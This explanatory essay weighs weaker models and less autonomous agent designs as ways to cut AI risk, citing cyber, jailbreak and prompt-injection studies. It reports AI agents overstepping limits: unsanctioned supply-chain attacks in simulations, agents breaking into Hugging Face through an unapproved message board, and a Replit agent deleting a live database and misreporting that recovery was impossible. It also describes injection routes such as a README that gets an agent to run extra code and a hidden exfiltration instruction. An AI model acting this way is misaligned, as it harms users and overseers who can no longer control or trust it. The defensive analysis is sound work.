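In December 2026, the AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, with its twelfth stopped by an unrelated fault.

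The models' cyber safeguards were off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A real company would probably be harder to break into, but these conditions matter less when comparing models.

The outside evaluator Irregular also compared the two generations. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* includes FrontierCyber, a set of challenges on real software and hardware, and CyScenarioBench, which tests longer attacks.

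| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was much weaker on most of these tests, but it still succeeded on 17 per cent of the hard challenges. Its failures on Zero Energy would support the claim that it can't break into similar networks, but not the broader claim that it can't hack.

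GPT-5.6 Sol is an older model rather than a small one. Anthropic's current range allows something closer to a comparison by size. Haiku is the smallest and cheapest model, Sonnet is in the middle and Opus is larger. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Opus 5.5 completed 67.6 per cent of the challenges on multi-stage cyber operations, Sonnet 5.5 completed 46.1 per cent and a pre-release version of Haiku 5.5 completed 3.3 per cent.

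A model with a very low success rate can still succeed if it tries enough times. In another test, Haiku 5.5 had to exploit known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. It ran code of its choosing in 4 of 410 attempts. If every attempt had the same chance of success, an attacker who tried 100 times would have about a 62 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

Dangerous abilities and useful ones don't always increase together. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) describes a model with general performance close to that of the larger Opus 4.8 but much lower cyber ability than the Opus models. If a company doesn't need strong cyber ability, switching from Opus 4.8 to Sonnet 5 would therefore remove much of that ability with little loss of general performance.

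Size may not be the main reason for such gaps. Claude Opus 5 is about as good as the more expensive Fable 5 on many tasks, but it is relatively weak at cyber attacks and biology. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi attributes this weakness partly to Anthropic avoiding the relevant training. It makes sense to compare models' scores on dangerous tasks instead of assuming that a cheaper model is safer.

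A more capable model may also be more likely to do harm that nobody asked for. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that the model, told only to complete a cyber evaluation, sometimes attacked software outside the exercise that other systems depended on. It did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) describes the model creating fake identities and adding malicious code to simulated open-source projects.

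The 29.2 per cent is not an estimate of how often this would happen in ordinary use, because other language models simulated the whole environment and the filters that normally block such activity were off. But on this evidence the weaker models had an advantage in both $p$ and $d$.

### Jobs where extra intelligence adds little

Some AI safety researchers argue for choosing a different balance of capability and danger for each job. The classic example is control of nuclear weapon silos. A brilliant model would do that job hardly any better than a mediocre one but would have an unusually good opportunity to cause a disaster. The same reasoning supports using the most capable models where little is at stake or where someone can easily check the work.

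At the support desk, this would mean keeping the frontier model away from live refunds but letting it write a sorting program that a person reviews before use. The advice is sensible if the weaker model is reliable enough for the sensitive job. A model that a stranger can manipulate into opening a silo is a poor choice, even if it could achieve little by its own planning. For a job like that, a conventional program or a person would probably be safer than any language model.

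### Small models with lighter safeguards

An AI company can use an inability argument to release a small model with fewer restrictions. For example, in October 2025 Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 under AI Safety Level 2 on its own scale of safeguards, while the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 were under the stricter Level 3. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* says this was because, in tests, the model posed only limited risks of helping to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

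Haiku 4.5 also had a statistically significantly lower overall rate of misaligned behaviour than both larger models in Anthropic's automated assessment. A small model can therefore be better behaved than a large one, at least in tests. But Haiku 4.5 may have behaved well partly because it recognised the tests. Anthropic said it did not publish full results from a separate set of three scenarios, such as blackmail and attempted murder, because Haiku 4.5 gave many clear signs in all three that it knew it was being tested (quoted in Willison, 2025). Sonnet 4.5 had the same problem, so it isn't clear which of the two models test recognition favours in the comparison.

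Haiku 4.5's successor, Claude Haiku 5.5, came out in October 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026) recommends it for classification and live customer support, among other uses, so the support desk might choose it. According to Pogorelec, its cyber safeguards are stricter than Haiku 4.5's but still somewhat lighter than those on Anthropic's other recent models. Because of these lighter safeguards, Haiku 5.5 can help with a wider range of defensive security work than Sonnet 5.5. Haiku 5.5 is also better than Haiku 4.5 at finding and exploiting software flaws, so one would expect stricter safeguards under the institute's template.

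### Resistance to jailbreaks and prompt injection

Weaker models can be easier to misuse. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. In OpenAI's own jailbreak tests about cyber attacks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. OpenAI also reports that Astra's advantage holds over longer sequences of actions.

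Multiplying these compliance rates by the success rates above gives a rough estimate of misuse risk. GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 41 per cent of the requests and succeeded on 17 per cent of Irregular's hard challenges, which gives 7.0 per cent. GPT-6 Astra complied with 8.5 per cent and succeeded on 39 per cent, which gives 3.3 per cent. By this measure, the older, weaker model is about twice as likely to carry out a hard attack for someone. But for an attack on a network like Zero Energy, the same calculation gives zero for Sol and 8.5 per cent for Astra.

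The requests and the challenges came from different tests, so these products are only an illustration. They also don't account for an attacker who keeps rewording a request until the model complies. Rewording helps less if the model lacks the skill to carry out the attack.

Haiku 5.5 did better than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on some safety tests and worse on others. Pogorelec reports that when models operating a computer received requests for things like surveillance and unauthorised data collection, Haiku 5.5 refused about 82.6 per cent, a higher rate than Sonnet 5.5 or Opus 5.5. Haiku 4.5 refused only 58.9 per cent. Against attackers who adapted their prompt injections to the model, Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's frontier models in coding and computer use. On a separate benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, it was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. Most of its remaining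 weakness on that benchmark was in using programs through a graphical screen.

These results suggest that a small model can resist attacks about as well as a large one if its developer trains it to, so a company can't infer a model's resistance from its size. Most of the tests left out the extra protections Anthropic runs in its products. Haiku 5.5 also did worse than before on longer conversations about weapons when the testers gave it no system prompt (the standing instructions a developer writes for a model). Anthropic advises developers who build on the model to add their own safeguards.

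Ordinary mistakes can be a bigger problem than attacks. In the smart home, the small Gemma4 E2B acted on most of the impossible requests with no attacker involved, while Claude Sonnet 5 made only one error in the whole device-control test.

### Training that weakens refusals

A company that downloads a safe model may make it less safe by training it. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, distilled three small "student" models from larger ones in the same families, using harmless instructions and answers. They measured how often the students complied with harmful requests. The two columns on the right compare students trained on plain text with students trained in the chat format, which adds special markers to separate the user's words from the model's.

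| Student | Test | Before training | After, plain text | After, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

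In the chat format, every student became more willing to help with harmful requests on both tests, and two of the rates more than tripled. Plain text did less damage, but it also taught the students less. The plain-text students gained only 16 to 53 per cent as much as the chat-format students in how closely their answers to ordinary instructions matched reference answers.

Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's format matters more than the teacher's. Their figures don't fit this conclusion very well. Llama's rate on HarmBench was 39.8 per cent when both models used the chat format, but only 13.4 per cent when the student alone did. Perhaps a mismatch between the formats makes the student learn less from the teacher, including less of whatever weakens its refusals.

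Even training a smaller model on a larger model's refusals can make it easier to jailbreak. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three smaller models on the responses of OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages. On 3,150 other prompts, jailbreaks succeeded against o1-mini 3.1 per cent of the time. Training raised the success rate from 5.0 to 21.6 per cent for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and from 5.7 to 8.3 per cent for Qwen3 8B. The rise for Llama 3 8B, from 12.5 to 13.9 per cent, was not statistically significant.

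The most likely cause is the kind of answer o1-mini gave. By an automatic count, about a third of its responses carefully discussed a sensitive subject without including anything harmful, instead of simply refusing. A small model may learn from these to discuss such subjects without learning to leave out the harmful parts. When Zhang and colleagues removed these responses, the jailbreak rate fell for two of the models.

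The rate also rose for the larger students in the study. It rose by 6.8 points for Gemma 3 12B and 0.9 points for Qwen3 14B, both less than for the smaller model from the same developer. But it rose by 8.4 points for Llama 2 13B, far more than for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The larger Gemma and Llama models come from different generations than the smaller ones, so these results don't isolate the effect of size.

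A support desk that trains a small model to draft replies should therefore repeat its safety tests after every round of training, even if the training data are harmless. It matters much less if a classifier stops refusing harmful requests, as long as the program accepts only the four queue names as output.

### Inherited flaws and unknown origins

A student can also copy unwanted traits from its teacher. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which students became more biased than their teachers, and in which a tiny number of deliberately corrupted examples in a teacher's training data affected its students. They suspect that something similar amplified o1-mini's own weaknesses in their experiment. The experiment didn't test this possibility, and the careful discussions of sensitive subjects are a simpler explanation.

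A company that downloads an open-weight model usually can't inspect its training data. If someone had trained the model to behave differently when its input contains a rare phrase, a test on 1,235 ordinary messages would almost certainly miss that behaviour. Hosted frontier models can have hidden flaws too, but their provider can correct a flaw for every customer at once. A company that runs its own copy has to learn about the problem and replace the model itself. It can reduce the risk by recording which version it downloaded and from whom, and by using ordinary code to enforce rules where possible instead of relying on the model to follow them.

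### How long a small model stays weak

An inability argument applies to one version of a model, and small models improve quickly. When Anthropic released Haiku 4.5, it described the model's coding performance as similar to that of Sonnet 4, which had been among the best available five months earlier. In the NVIDIA paper's example, SmolLM2, models with fewer than 2 billion parameters lag the frontier by about two years. The length of the lag therefore depends on what counts as small. Both figures come from people with a reason to present small models favourably, and they describe general abilities.

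The lag in hacking is less clear. Haiku 5.5 did better on the ExploitGym test than Sonnet 5, a mid-sized model about three months older. If small models were five months behind the frontier in all kinds of hacking, they would match GPT-6 Astra early in 2027. That looks unlikely because Haiku 5.5 scored 3.3 per cent on multi-stage operations, but a company shouldn't count on the gap lasting. In April 2026, the AI Security Institute reported the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. By December, two models had broken into its hardest one.

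The cheaper models' risk also rises in other ways. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the risk from misalignment as very low, but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. A company that automatically moves to the newest small model will therefore get more dangerous capability over time, whether or not its task needs it. The company can avoid this by keeping an old version that still passes its tests, although that version may be easier to trick than its successor, as Haiku 4.5 is.

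### When attackers still have frontier models

A company that uses a small model limits what its own system can do, but it can't control which models attackers use. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that, after the Zero Energy results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said organisations must reassess their resilience. If the support desk's small model is public, an attacker could use a frontier model to write thousands of prompt injections and try them on a copy of it. This would raise both $n$ and $p$ in the formula for expected harm, however cautious the company has been.

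A company whose support desk doesn't need a frontier model to sort messages may still need one to find weaknesses in its network before an attacker does. Its security team can run the model on a copy of the network, away from customers' messages.

A company that chooses a weaker model therefore mostly reduces the damage from its own mistakes and from people who take over its system. Where those are the main risks, the benefit doesn't depend on what other companies do.

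### Limiting ability inside one model

Some developers try to get the benefits of a weaker model without giving up the stronger one. In June 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable 5, the public form, passes questions on some risky topics to the weaker Opus 4.8. Mythos 5, which lacks some of these safeguards, went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 versions describes a similar arrangement.

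Ordinary escalation sends difficult cases to a stronger model, whereas this arrangement sends sensitive cases to a weaker one. The safeguards affect fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, and some of those involve harmless requests. A risky question that the safeguards don't detect will still reach the stronger model.

Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish between suppressing an ability and removing it. Training a model to refuse and filtering its answers mostly suppress the ability. Unlearning is meant to remove it from the model's parameters, but traces often remain and the ability can return. Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data is more thorough, but developers have to find nearly all of it, and a model may still be able to work out harmful information from harmless facts. Because each method has gaps, Siddiqui and colleagues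 recommend using several together.

Least-privilege language models are an attempt to adjust ability for each request. To build them, Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, apply the old security principle to a model's internal calculations. Much of a language model consists of matrices, which are large tables of parameters. The method rewrites selected matrices as sums of simple pieces and uses only the first $g$ of them:

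$$W(g) = \sum_{i=1}^{g} b_i\,a_i$$

Here $b_i$ is a column of numbers and $a_i$ is a row. A higher $g$ allows more calculations, and the highest setting restores the full model. Each training step uses the full setting and one lower setting chosen at random, so the model still works with fewer pieces. The aim is then to use the lowest average $g$ that reaches a target score, which is capability minimisation applied to one request at a time.

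On a task of checking whether brackets match, a 1-billion-parameter model did worse as $g$ fell, especially on hard examples. One method started with a low $g$ and raised it whenever the model was uncertain. This reached the target accuracy with a lower average $g$ than running the full model every time, but hard cases needed several passes. In a half-billion-parameter model, the researchers also reduced scores on chemistry exam questions, or on chemistry and biology together, with little effect on other subjects.

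These models are very small, and exam questions are very different from the knowledge needed to build a weapon. Rauba and colleagues warn that clever prompts or further training may recover the suppressed abilities. Raising the setting for uncertain cases is also questionable for safety, because dangerous requests are often difficult. An attacker who asked for something hard enough would get the full model, unless a separate check for danger kept the setting low.

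A separate small model that never had the dangerous ability is easier to defend because it has no setting to raise and no hidden ability to recover, although someone could still train it to do more. The support desk needs only four labels, so restricting a frontier model in a more complicated way would have little advantage over using the classifier.

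## What a less autonomous system does to risk

A sorting program that accepts only four queue names from its model can't send a refund, whatever the model outputs, because it has no code for issuing payments. This reduces the chance of one kind of failure to zero in an estimate of expected harm, whereas a better-behaved model only lowers it.

Training a model not to misuse a tool gives weaker protection than not giving it the tool. *SecPO* (2026) reports that its method for training models to resist prompt injections makes attacks less successful and more expensive, but 140 attacks on one benchmark still worked. In 75 of those, the model also finished the user's real task, so the user might not have noticed anything wrong. In one case, a project's README file listed an extra piece of code as a requirement, and the model wrote and ran it while making the repair the user had asked for.

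### Fewer tools, fewer permissions or a fixed order

A company can restrict an agent by removing tools, limiting what each tool may do, or fixing the order of steps, and each restriction rules out different harms.

| Restriction | Example at the support desk | What becomes impossible | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer tools | The agent has no refund tool | Any refund by the agent | A reply that reveals a customer's details |
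| Fewer permissions | The refund tool pays at most $50, and only to the card that paid | Large refunds and refunds to strangers | Many small refunds that nobody is owed |
| Fixed order | A program always checks the order before it calls the refund tool | A refund without a check | A refund after the check gives a wrong answer |

Only the fixed order of steps reduces autonomy in the strict sense. An agent with two harmless tools still chooses its own steps, but from fewer options.

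In a report on losing control of AI systems, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish a system's affordances, the means available to it, from its permissions to use them. They advise first asking whether the task needs an affordance, then limiting the permissions for those that remain. This order is sensible because an affordance that has been removed needs no permission rules.

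### Showing only the tools that a step needs

An agent may need a dangerous tool for only one step of a task. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026) tests a system that hides such tools until the agent needs them. The system has 100 tools for email, calendars and files, each with a risk label. For a risky tool, a trusted step must establish a specified fact before the agent can see the tool. For example, an agent replying to an email sees the send tool only after a trusted step has confirmed the recipient. If no trusted step can establish the fact, the tool stays hidden and the system asks a person.

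The attack test used 80 tasks in which a risky tool looks useful before the agent has authority to use it. Each task had three versions of a prompt injection, for a total of 240 trials. A simple program represented the worst possible model by following an injected instruction whenever the required tool was visible.

| Tools the agent can see | Risky tools visible per step | Attacks that succeeded |
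|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 26 | 100% |
| The ten that best match the request's wording | 2.66 | 100% |
| Those that could run at that point | 1.51 | 75% |
| Those needed for the next step | 0.20 | 25% |
| Those needed for the next step, with authorisation | 0.18 | 0% |

The agent completed every ordinary task under all five arrangements. Showing the agent only the tools that matched the wording of the request hid about nine in ten risky tools but stopped no attacks, presumably because the tool the attacker wanted also matched.

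Seven hosted models, including Claude Opus 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, gave the same 25 and 0 per cent in the last two arrangements. Both figures follow from the design of the test, since 20 of the 80 tasks offered a dangerous shortcut and a model can't call a tool that the software doesn't offer. More usefully, hiding the tools didn't stop the agent from finishing its work, and the authorisation step added only about 17 per cent to the models' token use. Iyer and Suresh Babu wrote the tools, tasks and attacks themselves, so hiding tools might hinder the agent more in a real system with less tidy tools.

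When the attacker could forge the authorisation, the attack success rate went back up to 25 per cent. Approval for a refund at the support desk must therefore come from the order system or a clerk, not from a message that says "your manager has approved this refund".

### The same model as a chatbot and as an agent

Removing tools is especially valuable because models that refuse harmful requests in chat often carry them out when they have tools. *AgentHarm* (2024), a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, found that models consistently refused more often in chat than on similar tasks with tools. *Mind the GAP* (2026) cites earlier work in which a browser agent built on GPT-4o pursued 98 of 100 harmful behaviours, although the model refused the same requests in chat. People had reworded the agent's prompts, so 98% isn't its rate for plain requests. Even a search tool can have this effect.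 *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) found that models usually refused less often once they could retrieve documents.

The gap between what models refuse in chat and what they do with tools had not closed by October 2026. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on 384 harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request came in a chat version and a version with tools, such as one for wire transfers. For the requests that a model refused in chat, the study counted how often the version with tools led to a forbidden call, such as one without the required approval. The two columns on the right show the effect of adding safety rules to the system prompt.

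| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call despite refusing in chat | With a neutral system prompt | With safety rules in the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 63% | 39% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 25% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 25% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 8% | 4% |

A low rate of unsafe calls doesn't always mean that a model chose its actions safely. Command R called a tool for only 11 per cent of the harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe. The safety rules helped all five models, though Qwen still made an unsafe call for 39 per cent of the requests it had refused in chat.

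Part of the gap could come from wording, because the versions with tools mention the tools and the chat versions don't. Wording probably doesn't explain all of it, since *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) found violations with tools even for identical prompts that had produced refusals in chat. None of the five models was at the frontier in late 2026, so current frontier models may do better. But a company shouldn't treat a model's safe behavior in chat as evidence of what it will do with a refund tool.

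### Fixing the plan before reading the message

Another defence against prompt injection is to settle the list of actions before any model reads text that an outsider could have written. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, call this "plan-then-execute", one of six patterns they describe. For example, if a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the boss, the assistant plans two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email the result to the boss's address. A malicious calendar entry can change the text of the email, but it can't add a third call.

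CaMeL, a system that extends this idea, uses two models. A planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program. When the program needs information from untrusted text, a separate model with no tools reads that text.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured what this protects against and its drawbacks in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. They used teams in which a coordinating agent hands work to specialised agents, and ran 949 attacks on each of five models.

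| Model | Attacks that succeeded without fixed plans | With a fixed plan for each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

Flash Lite may have looked safe because it was too weak to carry out the attacks. It completed only 28 per cent of the ordinary tasks when nobody was attacking it.

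Fixed plans lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points on a separate set of 112 professional tasks. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, and about 27 points for the other three. A planner has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any of that output, and weaker models do this badly.

Whether this is worth the cost depends on how much damage an attack does. Suppose fixed plans cut the success rate of attacks on the support desk's agent from 1.5 per cent to zero but also lower its task success by 13.4 points. With 1,000 injected messages a year, they would prevent 15 attacks but send about 147,000 more messages to clerks, at a dollar each. If an attack costs $1,000, the company spends $147,000 to save $15,000. If the agent can reach the internal network and an attack costs $20,000, the company saves $300,000, which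 is more than the plans cost. Even then, cutting off the network access would be cheaper. Refunds are also more regular than these professional tasks, so task success would probably fall by less, as it did in Kumar and colleagues' retail test.

The drop in task completion can be much larger for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because a planner that can't see the screen has to guess what is there. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) reports that a version of CaMeL with this limitation completed 18.5 per cent of one set of tasks. The paper's own design completed 86.2 per cent, and no attack on it succeeded. This design hides the whole screen from the planner by default, then reveals the parts that outsiders can't write to, such as menus and toolbars.

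A plan protects only against text that the planner hasn't read. If a customer's message counts as the user's request, an attacker can write the plan. *AutoDojo* (2026) found that defences work less well when a request leaves the choice of action to outside material, as in "do all the tasks on my to-do list". Nearly every request at a support desk is like this, because the message determines what should happen. The company therefore has to write the possible plans itself and let the model only choose among them. An attacker could still trick the model into choosing the wrong plan, but not into inventing a new one.

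### What still gets through a fixed plan

The main objection to fixed pipelines is that they pass on wrong or poisoned answers. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formalizes this objection. In one example, the model that reads the untrusted text copies private notes into a reply, and the pipeline sends the reply as usual.

Labelling the private data and blocking any call that would send it out stops this leak, but not all others. Suppose the plan takes one of two branches depending on an answer, and an attacker can see which branch it took. An injection can make the answer depend on the private notes, so the branch taken reveals something about the notes.

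Restricting the form of an answer removes most of the danger, because an answer that has to be yes or no can't carry an instruction. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) describes a web agent that can't see untrusted parts of a page and can only ask another model for answers of a fixed type. None of the attacks the researchers planted in pages succeeded. This protection depends on marking the untrusted parts correctly. Seip and colleagues report that when Qwen3.8-27B did the marking, it left 44.1 per cent of the untrusted free text visible.

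An answer can also have the right form and still be false, as when it gives an attacker's account number in place of the customer's. Seip and colleagues work out the expected value from trusted sources alone, then have ordinary code compare the answer with it. An attacker can make the comparison fail but can't get a chosen value accepted. For a refund, the trusted source is the payment record, and any account number that doesn't match it goes to a clerk. This doesn't help where no trusted record exists, such as when a customer says a parcel arrived damaged.

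### Two incidents

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted the live database of a customer, Jason Lemkin, during a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change. SFist (2025) reports that the agent had instructions to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". According to Fortune (2025), the agent told Lemkin that restoring the data wouldn't work, but he recovered it manually.

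The instruction was only text in the model's input, and nothing in the software enforced it. A less capable model might have ignored it just as easily. A coding agent needs to be able to change some database, so Replit couldn't have just removed the tool. But if the agent could have written only to a development copy, the same command would have destroyed only test data. After the incident, Replit made the separation between development and live databases automatic. It also improved its system for restoring data and developed a planning-only mode, in which the agent can discuss changes but not make them.

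A less autonomous design would have been harder to apply in the second case. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an attack that lasted several days and that the agents coordinated on an unapproved message board. Greenblatt (2026) reports, in a summary with the same title, that about 1,200 agents used the board, each in its own sandbox. Roughly 700 of them worked together towards goals they couldn't have reached alone, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

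A fixed order of steps would have defeated the purpose of the test, which was to find out what the agents could do when free to choose their own. OpenAI had also already tried to remove the important means of causing harm by isolating the agents from one another, but the isolation failed. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know its agents were attacking Hugging Face.

Fewer agents, shorter runs or an automatic stop at the first outside connection might have limited the damage. But the Axios article *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. A support desk can avoid this risk much more easily because it can do without a free-roaming agent.

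### Permissions that are harmless until combined

The agents at Hugging Face did together what none could have done alone, and checking each agent's permissions separately would miss that kind of risk. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) argues that least privilege is therefore not enough for agents. An agent with no access to sensitive data may still approve another agent's access, or write the notes that the approval depends on.

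Parisel's theory starts by measuring how far apart two actions are in the company's structure:

$$d(a,b) = F \times 2^{-(2D+1)}$$

Here $D$ is the depth of the smallest unit that contains the resources for both actions, with the whole company at depth 0. $F$ runs from 1 to 2 and is higher for more sensitive resources. In Parisel's example, $F$ is 1.75. Two resources in the same small team, at depth 3, are 0.014 apart. Resources in finance and engineering, which share only a division at depth 1, are 0.219 apart, and resources that share only the company are 0.875 apart. (The distance between two actions on the same resource is zero.)

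The next step is to draw a link from one agent to another if the first can write somewhere that the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages. The link counts only if the actions involved are at least a chosen distance apart. A system then has least autonomy if it meets three conditions:

- No agent's own actions, together with those of every agent it can influence, span more than a set distance.
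- The company has explicitly allowed every link.
- No agents can combine their powers in a forbidden way, for example when an agent can influence the one that approves its requests.

Suppose the support desk has one agent that requests refunds and another that approves them after reading the first one's notes. Each has only the permissions it needs. A customer could still write a message that plants a false statement in the notes and so get the refund approved. Reviewing either agent alone wouldn't reveal this path, but the theory's third condition is meant to.

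But with the settings in Parisel's example, the check would miss it. The threshold is 0.219, the distance between finance and engineering. If both refund agents work only with one team's resources, the distance is about 0.014, so the link doesn't count. The company could lower the threshold, but it would then have many more links to review. The distance also ignores what an action does, so the distance between reading a record and deleting it is zero. Parisel presents the theory as a way to find arrangements that deserve review, and nobody has yet tested how many real problems it finds or how many false alarms it raises.

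The claim behind the theory has better evidence. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave each agent in a team its own fixed plan and asked the team to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. The database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted, wrote the extra email into its own plan and sent it.

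Every attack that still worked against the individually protected teams followed this route. The researchers then made the agents pass instructions and data to each other separately, and none of the attacks succeeded. This lowered task success by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than 1 point for the two strongest models. The combination was therefore a weakness, but a small one in this test, because protecting each agent individually had already stopped nearly all the attacks.

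### Approvals that nobody reads

Many less autonomous designs rely on a person to approve risky steps. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, and Seip and colleagues raise the same concern about repeated security prompts. Neither paper measures how often this happens with AI agents, so a company has to measure it itself.

The number of approvals is the easiest thing to change. If an agent handles 300 refunds a day and asks for approval at each of four steps, clerks face 1,200 requests. At ten seconds each, these would take more than three hours, and clerks probably wouldn't read them all. If the company asks only about refunds above $100, there might be 30 requests a day, and a clerk could spend two minutes on each and finish in an hour.

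The company can also test clerks by planting requests they should reject. If clerks catch only 12 of 20, the approval step stops about 60 per cent of bad refunds of that kind, and the company should use that figure when it estimates the risk. Where a trusted record exists, an automatic comparison like the one in Seip and colleagues' design can replace the approval and avoid errors caused by fatigue. Requests to give an agent more access need the most care. Stix and colleagues expect that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting it.

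### Pressure to give agents more freedom

A company that restricts its agents may lose business to one that doesn't. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to give AI systems more tools and wider permissions, and to use them where more is at stake.

The evidence from companies is more mixed. The teams that Pan and colleagues surveyed limited their agents' steps mainly to keep them reliable, and fixed workflows were cheaper than agents in Kumar and colleagues' tests. So competition can favour the less autonomous system for regular work. But agents have become much better at long tasks since the survey, so reliability may now be less of a reason to limit them.

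The pressure is greater where a restriction makes the product worse. Fixed plans reduce task success less for stronger models, which should make the plans easier to adopt over time. But stronger models also resist more attacks without any plan, so the benefit is harder to see. GPT-5.5 had lower task success with fixed plans and no measurable gain in security, because none of the 949 attacks had worked on it without them. A company that looked only at those results would drop the plans. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that this result does not show immunity, since attackers who adapted their methods in a large separate test had some success against every frontier model they tried.
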